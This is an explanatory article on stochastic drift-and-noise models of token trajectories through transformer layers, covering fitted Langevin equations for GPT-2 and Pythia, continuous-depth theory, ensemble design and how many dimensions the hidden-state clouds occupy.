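# Stochastic models of how token representations move through the layers of a language model

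## Token trajectories, drift and noise

Stochastic models of token trajectories are equations that describe statistically how a language model's internal vectors change from one layer to the next. Their form comes from the physics of small particles in a fluid, where a particle's motion is the sum of an average movement, which depends on its position, and a random push. Researchers record the vectors for thousands of pieces of text, fit an equation of this form to them and check how well it reproduces the recordings.

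Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed the last token of thousands of text fragments through GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and fitted a linear average movement with Gaussian noise around it. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend Its Own Density*, Quemy (2026) fitted a related equation to one averaged path per vocabulary token in two small open Pythia models. Quemy also tested whether the average movement is linear and whether it runs toward the places where tokens crowd together.

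### The path of one token

A transformer, the network type behind today's language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts each token off with a vector, the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Every layer computes a correction for each token position and adds it to the vector already there:

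h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ), context)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector that represents one token position after layer ℓ, and the layer number ℓ is the depth. The function f differs between layers because each has its own weights. "Context" means the hidden states of earlier positions in the same text. They enter through attention, which copies information from one position to another in proportions that the network computes for each input. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the hidden state the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the embedding and the output of every layer so far.

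A layer is a nonlinear operation, even though it updates the hidden state by adding a correction to it. The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the hidden state is linear in the corrections, but each correction is a nonlinear function of the state before it. A vector added at layer 5 therefore alters every correction from layer 6 onward. A linear map may still approximate a layer well, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be measured.

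The sequence h(0), h(1), …, h(L) for one position is its token trajectory. At the end of it the network turns the last hidden state into a prediction:

scores = W · Norm(h(L)),  probability of token v = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over the vocabulary

W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. Norm is the final normalisation, which in GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Doubling every entry of h(L) therefore leaves the prediction almost unchanged. Two final states can be far apart and still predict the same next token, so the distance between hidden states is an imperfect guide to how much their difference affects the prediction. The model predicts the next token only from the final state at the last position, which the other positions influence through attention.

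### Many trajectories at once

A single trajectory through GPT-2 is a couple of dozen points in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and we can learn little from it alone. A set of several thousand trajectories is called an ensemble, and their positions at the same depth form a cloud. The simplest statistics of the ensemble are the mean position m and the covariance matrix, which is the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over the cloud. The matrix entry in row i and column j measures how far coordinates i and j vary together. For 1,024 coordinates, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, which is too many to look at, and no single coordinate has an obvious meaning.

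Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds more useful axes. Write the N hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix M and factor it:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the cloud extends most. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure the extent along each direction, and V records where each token sits. If the analyst first subtracts the mean, the square of a singular value divided by N is the variance along its direction. Suppose 100 points in a plane form a cigar shape along the diagonal, with variance 4 lengthwise and 0.25 across. The singular values are then 20 and 5, and the long direction accounts for 94% of the variance.

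Without subtracting the mean, the first direction points mainly from the origin to the middle of the cloud, so the first singular value mostly measures how far the cloud as a whole has moved. Sarfati and colleagues decompose the raw positions, and in their data the tokens do lie in a narrow band along that first direction, all at a similar distance from the origin.

### Drift and noise on one number

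Suppose the hidden state were a single number x, and depth a clock t that ticks once per layer. Let the rule be

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is a new Gaussian random number at every tick, with mean zero and variance 0.19. A token at x = 2 moves on average to 1.8. The predictable part of the movement, here −0.1x, is the drift, and ε is the noise term. After ten ticks the expected position is 0.70 and the variance around it is 0.88, so by then the starting point tells one rather little.

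At each tick, the variance of the ensemble becomes 0.81 times its old value plus 0.19. A variance of 1 stays at 1, and any other starting variance moves toward 1. Without noise, the drift pulls all tokens toward zero, and a cloud of width 1 shrinks to 0.28 after twelve ticks. A fitted equation with too little noise, or the wrong kind of noise, will tend to produce clouds that are too narrow, even if its drift is exactly right.

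In the same example, R² depends heavily on whether the fit is scored on positions or on steps. R², the usual score, is the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction explains. In the long run, the drift explains 81% of the variance of the next position, but only 5% of the variance of the step from one position to the next (0.01 out of 0.20). An R² for positions can therefore be high merely because tokens do not move far in one layer.

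If the clock ticks faster and faster while each push becomes smaller, the rule becomes a Langevin equation, after the French physicist Paul Langevin:

dx = a(x, t) dt + s(x, t) dW

The first term is the drift. In the second, dW is a Gaussian push with variance dt, independent of earlier pushes, and s scales it. With a = −0.105x and s² = 0.211, the equation gives the factor 0.9 and the noise variance 0.19 over one full tick, up to rounding.

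A Langevin equation generates individual paths. The matching Fokker-Planck equation describes the probability density p(x, t) of the whole ensemble:

∂p/∂t = −∂(a p)/∂x + ½ ∂²(s² p)/∂x²

The equation's first term moves probability along with the drift, and its second spreads it out. The equation is deterministic, so the density at one moment determines the density at every later moment. In the example, the density settles into a bell curve with variance 1, where the inward pull and the outward spreading cancel. With many dimensions, a becomes a vector at each point, and s² becomes a matrix that describes how strong the random pushes are in each direction and how pushes in different directions are correlated.

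After the density in the example settles, the tokens keep moving, but the density would be the same if they all stayed still. A simulated cloud can therefore match the real cloud at every layer even if its tokens move very differently from the real ones, so comparing only the clouds does not test the law of motion.

The toy model applies the same rule indefinitely, while a language model applies a different function at each of perhaps a dozen or two dozen layers and then stops. The fitted drift and noise therefore have to change with depth, and the trajectories have no long-run behavior to settle into.

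### Why a deterministic network gets a random term

A language model computes the same hidden states every time it runs on the same text, apart from rounding errors. Randomness enters only afterwards, if the program samples the next word from the predicted distribution. The fitted equation has a random term because its drift depends only on the token's current position, while the function f also takes the context as an input.

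If two prompts of equal length end in "river bank" and "savings bank", both copies of "bank" start at the same point in GPT-2, because the starting vector depends only on the token and its place in the text. After the first layer their positions differ, because attention has brought in information from different neighbouring tokens. An equation whose only input is the starting position must predict the same next position for both. Its best prediction on average is the midpoint, which misses both. The gap between the true position and the predicted one is the fit residual, and the modeller represents the residuals across thousands of prompts with a probability distribution.

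Sarfati and colleagues state that the trajectories are deterministic and that the random component of their model covers the error of a linear extrapolation from position alone. This error comes from both the missing context and the choice of a linear drift. Any curvature in the true average movement ends up in the fit residual, and a better drift would remove that part. Quemy is similarly cautious about the noise in his own equation, describing it as "what the drift leaves unexplained, not a diffusion we have established".

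The classical case is a pollen grain in water, which jitters because water molecules hit it. Someone who tracked every molecule would need no randomness to explain the grain's path. Physicists instead write an equation for the grain alone, with friction for the average effect of the molecules and a random force for the rest of their effect.

The comparison with a Brownian grain explains why noise appears, but it describes the kind of noise less well. A grain takes an enormous number of hits in any observable instant, and the hits in one instant are almost unrelated to those in the next, so independent Gaussian pushes describe them well. In a language model, the unseen part of the computation is a few dozen other tokens, and they are the same tokens at every layer. If "river" pushes "bank" to one side at layer 3, it may well push it the same way at layer 4. A Langevin equation treats successive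 pushes as independent, which is a substantial assumption for token trajectories.

### Equations from the architecture

A separate line of work derives equations of this general kind from the network's design, without recorded hidden states. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) started from the residual update, which adds f to the current state. A numerical solver does the same when it approximates a smooth curve by short straight segments, so with more layers and smaller steps the update becomes dh/dt = f(h, t), a differential equation without noise. On the MNIST handwritten digits, one network they built in this form reached 0.42% error, against 0.41% for an ordinary residual network with almost three times as many parameters. This shows that a network designed with continuous depth can work, but it is not evidence that GPT-2's 24 separate layers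 trace a smooth curve.

Attention requires a further step, because the tokens of a text influence one another. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treated the tokens of one prompt as interacting particles and proved that, if the weights stay the same at every layer, the particles gather around limiting objects that depend on where they started. Later that year the same group, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), placed the particles on a sphere, which stands in for normalisation, and studied the equation

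dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j A_ij x_j ),  with A_ij proportional to exp(β x_i·x_j)

Each token moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens in the prompt, with similar tokens weighted more heavily. β sets how sharply the weights favor similar tokens, and P_i removes the part of the motion that would carry the token off the sphere. The token density obeys a Fokker-Planck equation with no diffusion term, in which the velocity depends on the density itself. In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then slowly merge until all the tokens are at one point.

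This result depends on a heavily simplified equation, with no feed-forward networks and with every weight matrix equal to the identity. The paper also offers evidence from a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, in which the tokens of one Wikipedia paragraph grow more alike over 24 layers. But ALBERT, unlike GPT-2, uses the same weights at every layer, as the theory assumes.

The word "ensemble" also means different things in the two lines of work. For Geshkovski and his co-authors, it is the particles of one prompt, which act on each other, while for Sarfati and colleagues it is trajectories from thousands of separate prompts, which never interact. The theory therefore includes the context that the fitted equations leave out, but it assumes weights that no trained language model has.

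In more recent theory, the noise comes from random weights. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) draws the weights at random for every layer and attention head, as they are before training starts. Each update is then the sum of a drift, which is the average update over the possible weights, and a fluctuation around that average. Over L layers with step size η, the drift adds up to about ηL, while the fluctuations partly cancel and add up only to the square root of αηL, where α grows with the step size and shrinks with the number of heads. If αηL tends to zero, the noise disappears and an ordinary differential equation remains. If it stays of moderate size, the limit is a stochastic equation with both drift and noise. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this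 type for networks with feed-forward blocks. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) proves one with randomness only in the value matrices, which determine what attention copies.

The noise in these proofs comes from the random weights, and all tokens in the network share it. Training then fixes the weights. Koubbi and colleagues point out that training also makes weights at different depths depend on one another, so their independence assumption holds strictly only before training. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) arrives at a transformer-like scheme with noise in it, and lists the noise as the one ingredient that a real, deterministic transformer block lacks. When Sarfati and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, the trajectories ran in nearly parallel lines, the fit residuals were far from Gaussian, and the noise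 law fitted to the trained model no longer held. The randomness in their equation comes from applying trained weights to many different texts, and the random-weight theorems do not account for it.

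## Choosing which trajectories to study

The random term in a fitted equation stands for differences between texts, so the equation depends on which texts the researcher runs through the model. It also depends on what counts as one trajectory. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 100 paths through the layers, and a researcher can keep them all, keep only the last one, or average paths that have something in common. Sarfati and colleagues keep the last path of each prompt, while Quemy averages. Other researchers follow the model's state along the text it generates instead of through the layers.

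### One path per fragment of text

Sarfati and colleagues took the text of Thoreau's *Walden* from Project Gutenberg, converted it to tokens and cut it into consecutive 50-token chunks, ignoring sentence and word boundaries. They ran each chunk through GPT-2 medium separately, so the model had no access to the preceding text. They recorded only the vector at the last position after each of the 24 layers, before the final normalisation.

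They report ensembles of 3,000 to 14,000 chunks. *Walden* has a little over 100,000 words, or roughly 3,000 chunks of 50 tokens, so the largest ensembles presumably consist of shorter chunks.

Keeping only the last position of each chunk still samples ordinary tokens of the book. Attention in GPT-2 uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the state at position 50 would be the same if the text continued. But every trajectory has the same amount of context, 49 preceding tokens, and every starting vector includes the same position vector, which marks a token's place in the text.

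The network actually computed each of these paths for a particular prompt, but no path occurs twice. If two paths diverge, the ensemble alone does not show whether the last token or the words before it caused the divergence.

### One average path per next token

Quemy groups positions by the word that comes next. For a vocabulary token v, let n be the number of positions in the corpus whose next token is v. The path of v is the average of their hidden states, taken separately at every depth:

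h_v(ℓ) = (1/n) · (sum of h_t(ℓ) over the n positions t that precede v)

His example is "dog", in a corpus that contains "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog". The path of "dog" is the average of the hidden states at "the" and "her", and does not include the hidden state at "dog" itself. At depth 0 it is the average of the embeddings of "the" and "her", and after the last layer it is the average of the two vectors from which the model predicts the next word. Pythia adds no position vector to the embeddings, so the starting point depends only on which words precede "dog" and how often.

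The next word in the corpus determines which path a position belongs to. After "He walked the", the model spreads its prediction over "dog", "streets", "plank" and other plausible words, but the position counts entirely toward "dog" if that is the next word in the text. The end of the path is therefore an average over states that predict "dog" with very different confidence.

Quemy used 25,000 articles from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the first 128 tokens of each. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so each path has 13 points, each a vector of 768 numbers. After he dropped tokens that occurred fewer than five times, 25,268 paths remained, and he fitted his equations to 20,214 of them (80%). For the 24-layer Pythia-410M, he used 9,549 paths for fitting.

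Quemy averages because context shapes every trajectory, so each would probably be unique, and he did not expect to be able to study unique trajectories statistically. This isn't a strong reason, because Sarfati and colleagues do study them statistically, and Quemy repeats several of his own tests on individual positions. A better argument for averaging is that it gives each vocabulary token one identity through all the layers, so one can fit the equation on some tokens and test it on others, or check whether a token keeps its place in the cloud.

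The average has a sampling error, because another set of articles would give a slightly different average. Quemy measured this error by randomly splitting each token's occurrences into two halves and comparing their averages. For tokens with five occurrences, the error is 40% of the typical distance between the positions of different tokens. It is 21% for tokens with ten to a hundred occurrences and 2% for those with more than a thousand. The error falls about as expected for independent occurrences, where the error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. He measured it only at the final layer, so the error at earlier layers is unknown.

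The corpus has at most 3.2 million positions, or about 127 per path on average. But a few very common tokens make up much of any text, so the typical path is built from far fewer. Quemy lists the noisier paths of rare tokens as a limitation of his method. A path built from five occurrences also retains much of their specific contexts, whereas almost none of that remains in a path built from thousands.

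Averaging also hides part of what a layer does. Suppose a layer moves a state x by x²/10. States at 1 and 3 then move by 0.1 and 0.9, an average of 0.5, but a state at their midpoint, 2, would move by only 0.4. The movement of the mean therefore depends on how widely the individual states spread around it, and averaging discards that information. If the layer moved every state by a fixed multiple of x, the average movement would equal the movement at the midpoint. So averaging preserves the linear part of a layer exactly, while the parts that depend on context point in different directions for different sentences and largely cancel. In Quemy's data, the non-affine share of a step is 17% for individual states and 3% for the means. No single prompt produces the averaged path of "dog", and a law that predicts that path well may do worse on single prompts.

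### Random text and random weights

The average path of a set of trajectories is interesting only if other inputs or other weights would give a different path. Sarfati and colleagues checked for such differences with three comparison ensembles.

The researchers first fed GPT-2 strings of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. In their plot of 10-token strings, these trajectories gather around a path close to that of the *Walden* text. A perceptron, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through the space, could still separate the two ensembles at every layer. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can often split even randomly labelled points if there are fewer than about 2,000 of them. But the researchers trained the perceptron on nearly 10,000 trajectories and tested it on others, so the difference between the ensembles is real.

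The difference is harder to interpret. A random string nearly always ends in a rare word or word fragment, whereas a chunk of *Walden* often ends in a comma or a "the", and a classifier could tell them apart from that alone. To test whether the path depends on the text making sense, a fairer comparison would have been chunks of *Walden* with their tokens in random order. The closeness of the two paths is more informative. Much of the movement common to Thoreau's sentences also occurs with random strings, so it probably comes from the weights more than from the language. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in how its trajectory deviates from the common path.

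The second comparison is the network with random weights, where the noise law failed. Its tokens still move away from their starting points, but they follow straight, nearly parallel lines and keep the same neighbors.

In a broader survey, trajectories were far from straight by one measure, which seems at first to contradict the straight lines. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) ran 1,200 prompts from six standard benchmarks, including science questions and school mathematics, through a large collection of open models. To compute its line-shape score, it rescaled every step of a trajectory to length 1, laid the steps end to end, and divided the number of layers by the distance from start to finish. A perfectly straight path scores 1. The average was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained ones, so untrained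 paths were less straight. The untrained average is near what steps in unrelated directions would give. Such steps are almost perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so L of them cover a distance of only about √L, and the score is also about √L, which is 5.7 for 32 layers and 6.3 for 40.

Both results may be right. Sarfati and colleagues draw their trajectories along a few leading singular directions, the first of which points roughly from the origin to the middle of the cloud. A path made of perpendicular steps gets closer to its end point by a similar amount at every layer, so it looks straight along such an axis even though it turns sharply in the full space. If this explains the picture, the trajectories are straight only in the projection, and the finding that they are parallel is sounder, because random layers push all tokens in much the same way.

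In the third comparison, the first twelve layers kept their trained weights and layers 13 to 24 got random ones. The tokens moved normally through the trained half, then only diffused around the positions they had reached after layer 12. A likely cause is that initial weights are small, so a random layer adds little to a vector that twelve trained layers have enlarged. The experiment shows that the later movement needs trained weights, but not whether their size or their arrangement matters. Shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix would be a stricter test, because it would keep the sizes and destroy the arrangement.

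These comparisons set a trained network against random ones and leave out the training in between. *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, a talk by Liu, Sarfati and colleagues at a meeting of the American Physical Society, reported that language models progress through distinct learning stages, based on the same kind of trajectories in several models. The published abstract gives no numbers and does not name the models or the stages, and no paper with the analysis seems to have followed, so the claim is only weakly supported so far.

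Published work on related quantities makes it plausible that the stochastic equation changes in stages during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) examined checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, of the open OLMo-2 and Pythia models. It tracked how evenly the variance of the hidden states spreads over directions and found three phases, at intermediate layers as well as at the last. Aubry and colleagues found that trajectories in Pythia 12B grow straighter as training proceeds. Neither result involves a fitted drift or noise term, so testing whether the equation changes in stages would require refitting it at successive checkpoints.

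### Other books, lengths and kinds of prompt

Sarfati and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, using the *Walden* chunks each time.

Their later work suggests that the choice of book matters. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into chunks in the same way and recorded last-token states in Llama 3.2 1B. With long enough chunks and in deep enough layers, a linear classifier could tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy. A small neural network identified which of thirteen books a 128-token chunk came from with 75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing, and it disproportionately confused books by the same author. The books were still separable when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each chunk, so vocabulary probably accounts for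 much of the separation.

The classifier needed only about 16 leading principal directions to reach its best accuracy. The differences between books therefore lie along directions in which the clouds extend far, and these directions weigh heavily in any fit. A cloud built from several books would extend in directions in which the *Walden* cloud does not, and a drift fitted to *Walden* alone contains little information about movement along them.

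In the same experiments, the two novels were hard to separate with 8-token chunks, and accuracy rose with chunk length up to 128 tokens, while the estimated number of dimensions of each cloud hardly changed. More context seems to move a cloud elsewhere in the space without making its shape more complicated. If so, an equation fitted at 50 tokens might keep its form at 500 but would need a new mean and new singular directions. The *Walden* chunks use about a twentieth of the 1,024 tokens GPT-2 accepts.

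The *Walden* chunks also cover only one kind of task, which is continuing descriptive and argumentative prose. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) measured how sharply trajectories bend in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. Prompts that required reasoning or analogy had a mean curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees), compared with 0.27 to 0.31 radians for prompts that differed only in surface form. An ensemble from a single book would average over such differences or miss them. However, Aubry and colleagues found that the line-shape score varied little across their benchmark prompts. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a path can bend more at each layer and still cover a similar overall distance. All six benchmarks also consist of test questions, so they offer no comparison with plain prose.

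Quemy's corpus is wider in subject but uniform in style, and Pythia was probably trained on it, because its training data, the Pile, includes English Wikipedia. He repeated his main tests on the Pile itself, which also contains code, scientific papers and web pages, and reached the same conclusions about linearity and the density gradient. This is good evidence that those conclusions do not depend on encyclopedia prose. Neither study reports the harder test of fitting the equation on one kind of text and scoring it on another.

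## Measuring how many dimensions the trajectories occupy

Each hidden state of GPT-2 medium consists of 1,024 numbers, but a cloud of hidden states may extend noticeably in far fewer directions. This matters because, as the number of directions grows, a flexible drift soon has more coefficients than there are trajectories to fit them to. A quadratic drift, which uses the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates, needs 296,065 coefficients for each coordinate it predicts if its input is a full Pythia-160M state of 768 numbers, but only 153 if its input is 16 coordinates. Quemy has 20,214 paths for fitting it.

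Researchers count dimensions in at least three ways: by the directions that hold most of the variance in the cloud of states, the directions that affect the model's prediction, or the directions in which a state's nearest neighbours lie. The three counts can differ by a factor of ten, and they would differ even with unlimited data because they measure different properties of the cloud.

### Counting by variance

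Once the analyst has subtracted the mean, the singular directions of a cloud are its principal components, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. The simplest count is the number of components that together hold, say, 90% of the variance. The participation ratio needs no such threshold. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which computes it for the residual stream at each layer, gives the formula

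PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If d directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is d. For variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1 it is 100/34, or 2.9, so two strong and two weak directions count as about three.

One very large variance can distort the participation ratio badly. A cloud with variance 1 in each of 1,000 directions has a ratio of 1,000. If the variance along one direction rises to 1,000, the ratio drops to 4, although the cloud is as wide as before in the other 999. The number of components needed to hold 90% of the variance drops only from 900 to 801.

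Trained models contain such directions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a few coordinates whose values are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values occur nearly always at a single token position and are largely the same for every input. Their effect on a dimension count depends on the ensemble. If a researcher pools all positions of a text, that position dominates the variance. An ensemble of last tokens usually leaves it out, since it is often the first position.

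The measurements vary widely between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B is around 8,000, while values in Llama-3-8B only reach 30 to 40. Where models have very large values in the middle layers, one or two components hold 50 to 90% of the variance there, while models without them need hundreds of components. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found less concentration, with 9% of the variance in the largest coordinate on average and 19% in the top five. As a check, it recomputed its counts after clipping those five coordinates at three standard deviations. Other researchers have trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by replacing the standard optimizer, so a low dimension count based on variance may reflect how a model was trained more than any property of language.

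The count also depends on the prompts. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the participation ratio in a part of the hidden space close to the model's output. The ratio was about 4 on one set of prompts and about 14 on another, but it did not grow with the width of the model. A 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 coordinates and a 120-billion-parameter model with 2,880 had similarly low ratios on matched prompts. A count from an ensemble drawn from a single book therefore applies, at best, to that book.

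### Counting by effect on the prediction

Variance is an unreliable guide to what affects the model's next-token prediction. Some of it comes from differences in vector length, which the final normalisation removes. A direction with little variance can also matter if a later layer amplifies it.

Sarfati and colleagues therefore tested how many directions they could remove before the prediction changed. After every layer, they wrote the last token's hidden state as a sum over that layer's 1,024 singular directions and kept only the terms for the first K. At the end they compared the resulting next-token distribution p_K with the true distribution p by their KL divergence:

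KL = sum over all tokens v of p_K(v) · log( p_K(v) / p(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For comparison, the researchers also computed the average divergence between predictions for unrelated inputs.

The divergence rose very slowly as they reduced K from 1,024 to about 256, where it was about 10% of the value for unrelated inputs. They concluded that for next-token prediction the trajectories are "quasi-256-dimensional".

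A tenth of the baseline is still a noticeable error. Their plot extends to a divergence of 6, and if the baseline is near the top, a tenth of it is roughly 0.5, which is the divergence between a 50–50 prediction over two words and a 95–5 prediction. The test is demanding because the errors of 24 successive truncations can build up. But the researchers describe the truncation only for the last token, and if the earlier positions kept their full vectors, attention could restore part of the lost information at the next layer, making the test more lenient. A comparison with 256 randomly chosen directions would show how much the choice of directions contributes.

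Reading a prediction out of a single layer takes fewer directions. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained affine maps that predict the model's final output from the hidden state at an intermediate layer. They cite their earlier work, in which maps with a rank of 3 to 10% of the width did as well as full-rank maps. For a width of 1,024, that would be about 30 to 100 directions. They stress that the hidden state need not be low-rank. The rest of the state may hold information that the map cannot turn into a prediction, or that later layers use for something else.

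*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) directly measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the hidden states. For each layer, it identifies the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive, moves the hidden states by equal distances inside and outside that set, and records the change in KL divergence. The effective number of sensitive directions grows with depth, especially in the middle and later layers, but stays far below the width, and many of the remaining directions have almost no effect. The equal distances are artificial because real states differ more in some directions than in others, whereas Sarfati and colleagues' truncation removes differences that actually occur in the ensemble.

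### Directions that turn with depth

The singular directions turn slightly from each layer to the next, and the turns add up over 24 layers. Sarfati and colleagues therefore call it unrealistic to keep the same 256 directions at every layer and discard the other 768. They infer that the trajectories lie on a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions inside the full space. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, as the surface of a ball looks flat from close up.

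A twisted ribbon, for example, is a two-dimensional surface that needs three-dimensional space. Its cross-section at any height is a straight line, but the line points north at the bottom and east further up.

Part of their argument is that expressing the leading singular directions between the first and last layers takes all the original coordinates. This is weak evidence, because a direction that stayed the same in every layer would also need all 1,024 coordinates if it were oblique to the axes. A better test would pool the leading 256 directions from every layer and count how many are independent. The evidence also concerns one flat subspace per layer, and the truncation test cannot show whether the cloud is curved inside any of them.

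Quemy's choice of coordinates is relevant to the first of these points, though he used a different model and different averaged paths. To compare steps at different layers, he needed one set of axes for all depths. He pooled a sample of 8,000 tokens at all 13 depths, scaled each layer's cloud to the same size so that the longer vectors of later layers would not dominate, and computed the principal components. He tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 components and reports his main results at 16, the number used in an earlier study of linear maps between layers.

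The 16 components capture 82.7% of the pooled variance, but they capture 12% of the variance at layer 0, 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output. A law in these coordinates therefore leaves out 88% of the variation between starting points and about half of the variation in the states from which the model predicts the next token.

The starting cloud could have few dimensions despite the 12% share at layer 0, because it could extend in directions other than the shared 16. If the directions turn with depth, we would expect the low shares at both ends of the network.

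The pooled figure of 82.7% is odd. If each layer counted equally, the eleven layers between the first and the last would have to average 92% to produce it, well above the 79% in the middle. Quemy probably computed the pooled share differently from the single-layer shares, which are the better guide to what the reduction loses.

### Counting neighbours

The third method uses a small region around each point. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so doubling the distance multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by about 1,000 in ten. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically much farther away than the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 5% farther.

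These estimates are much lower than 256. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the dimension peaks at 19 to 22 in each of six models, although their widths range from 768 to 2,048.

A curved cloud can have a low local dimension and still need many straight axes. Points on a circle have a local dimension of 1 but need two axes, and a curve that winds through a large space may need hundreds. An experiment by Quemy indicates that the real cloud is curved. He built an artificial flow that is exactly affine in all 768 coordinates, apart from added noise, and examined it in his 16 components. The flow looked nonlinear at all 12 transitions when applied to the real cloud, but at none when applied to a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance. The two clouds have the same participation ratio, so the difference must come from the shape of the real cloud, which he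 describes as bent.

Sampling explains another part of the gap. Nearest-neighbour estimators tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high, because a few thousand points cover such a space so sparsely that even nearest neighbours are far apart. An estimated local dimension of 20 is therefore better read as a rough lower bound than as the number of coordinates a stochastic equation needs.

### How the count changes with depth

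Several studies find that local dimension rises and then falls through the network. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last-token representations of 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words, in models whose representations have at least 3,500 coordinates. The dimension peaked in the middle layers, and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that the peak was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models, so it depends on both training and meaningful input.

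Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found instead that shuffling the tokens of a prompt increased the dimension. They measured the cloud formed by all the tokens of a single prompt, while the other two studies compared last tokens across thousands of prompts. Disorder could plausibly scatter the tokens within a prompt while making the last tokens of different prompts more similar. The results across prompts are more relevant to the stochastic equations, which describe last tokens or averages across many texts.

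The effective rank, a variance-based count related to the participation ratio, follows a different curve. Lombardo and colleagues averaged it over 16 million tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. It rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers, then stayed level through the middle, apart from a dip of about 80 dimensions in the smallest Qwen model. The rank of the updates that the layers add fell near the end in seven of the eight models, while the size of the updates grew up to tenfold. The last layers therefore move the tokens strongly along a few directions, so an equation with a single noise level and a smoothly varying drift will fit worst there.

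In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the early layers. They recorded the representation of the last token in 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, before each attention and feed-forward step, and computed one set of principal components from all 64 recording points. The early layers needed more components than the later ones to explain the same share of variance, which they interpreted as variance spread over more dimensions.

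The pooling may explain much of this. Activations in their data grow with depth, and they did not rescale the layers before pooling, so the components mostly reflect the late layers. Early states fit those components poorly even if they occupy few directions themselves. Computing components separately for each layer would show whether the early states really spread over more directions. Fernando and Guitchounts also used a small neural network to compress each state to two numbers, and the average path through the layers was a smooth curve. They suggest that this simplicity may come from the task, because processing ordinary Wikipedia text is probably less demanding than complex reasoning.

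### Whether the cloud is a manifold

A manifold has the same kind of neighbourhood around every point, so its dimension can differ only between separate pieces. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) tested whether the embedding table, the list of starting vectors for the whole vocabulary, fits this description. Around each token they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r, and plotted the count against r on logarithmic axes. The slope of the curve is the local dimension.

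In GPT-2, the median dimension was 15.8 around tokens that contain a digit and 498 around other tokens. Many curves had a sharp bend, which suggests that the dimension around the token changes at a certain distance. The paper concludes that the embeddings form a stratified space, in which pieces of different dimension meet, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) turned this into a statistical test in a follow-up paper, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They counted a bend as a violation if the slope changed more than chance would explain. They also allowed for a "fibre bundle", roughly a manifold with extra thickness. A cable, for example, is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance. The slope for such a shape can only fall as the distance grows, so a rise counts as a violation. The test found 33 to 68 irregular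 tokens in each of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Fewer of them also violated the fibre-bundle condition, with 19 cases in GPT-2 and none in Pythia.

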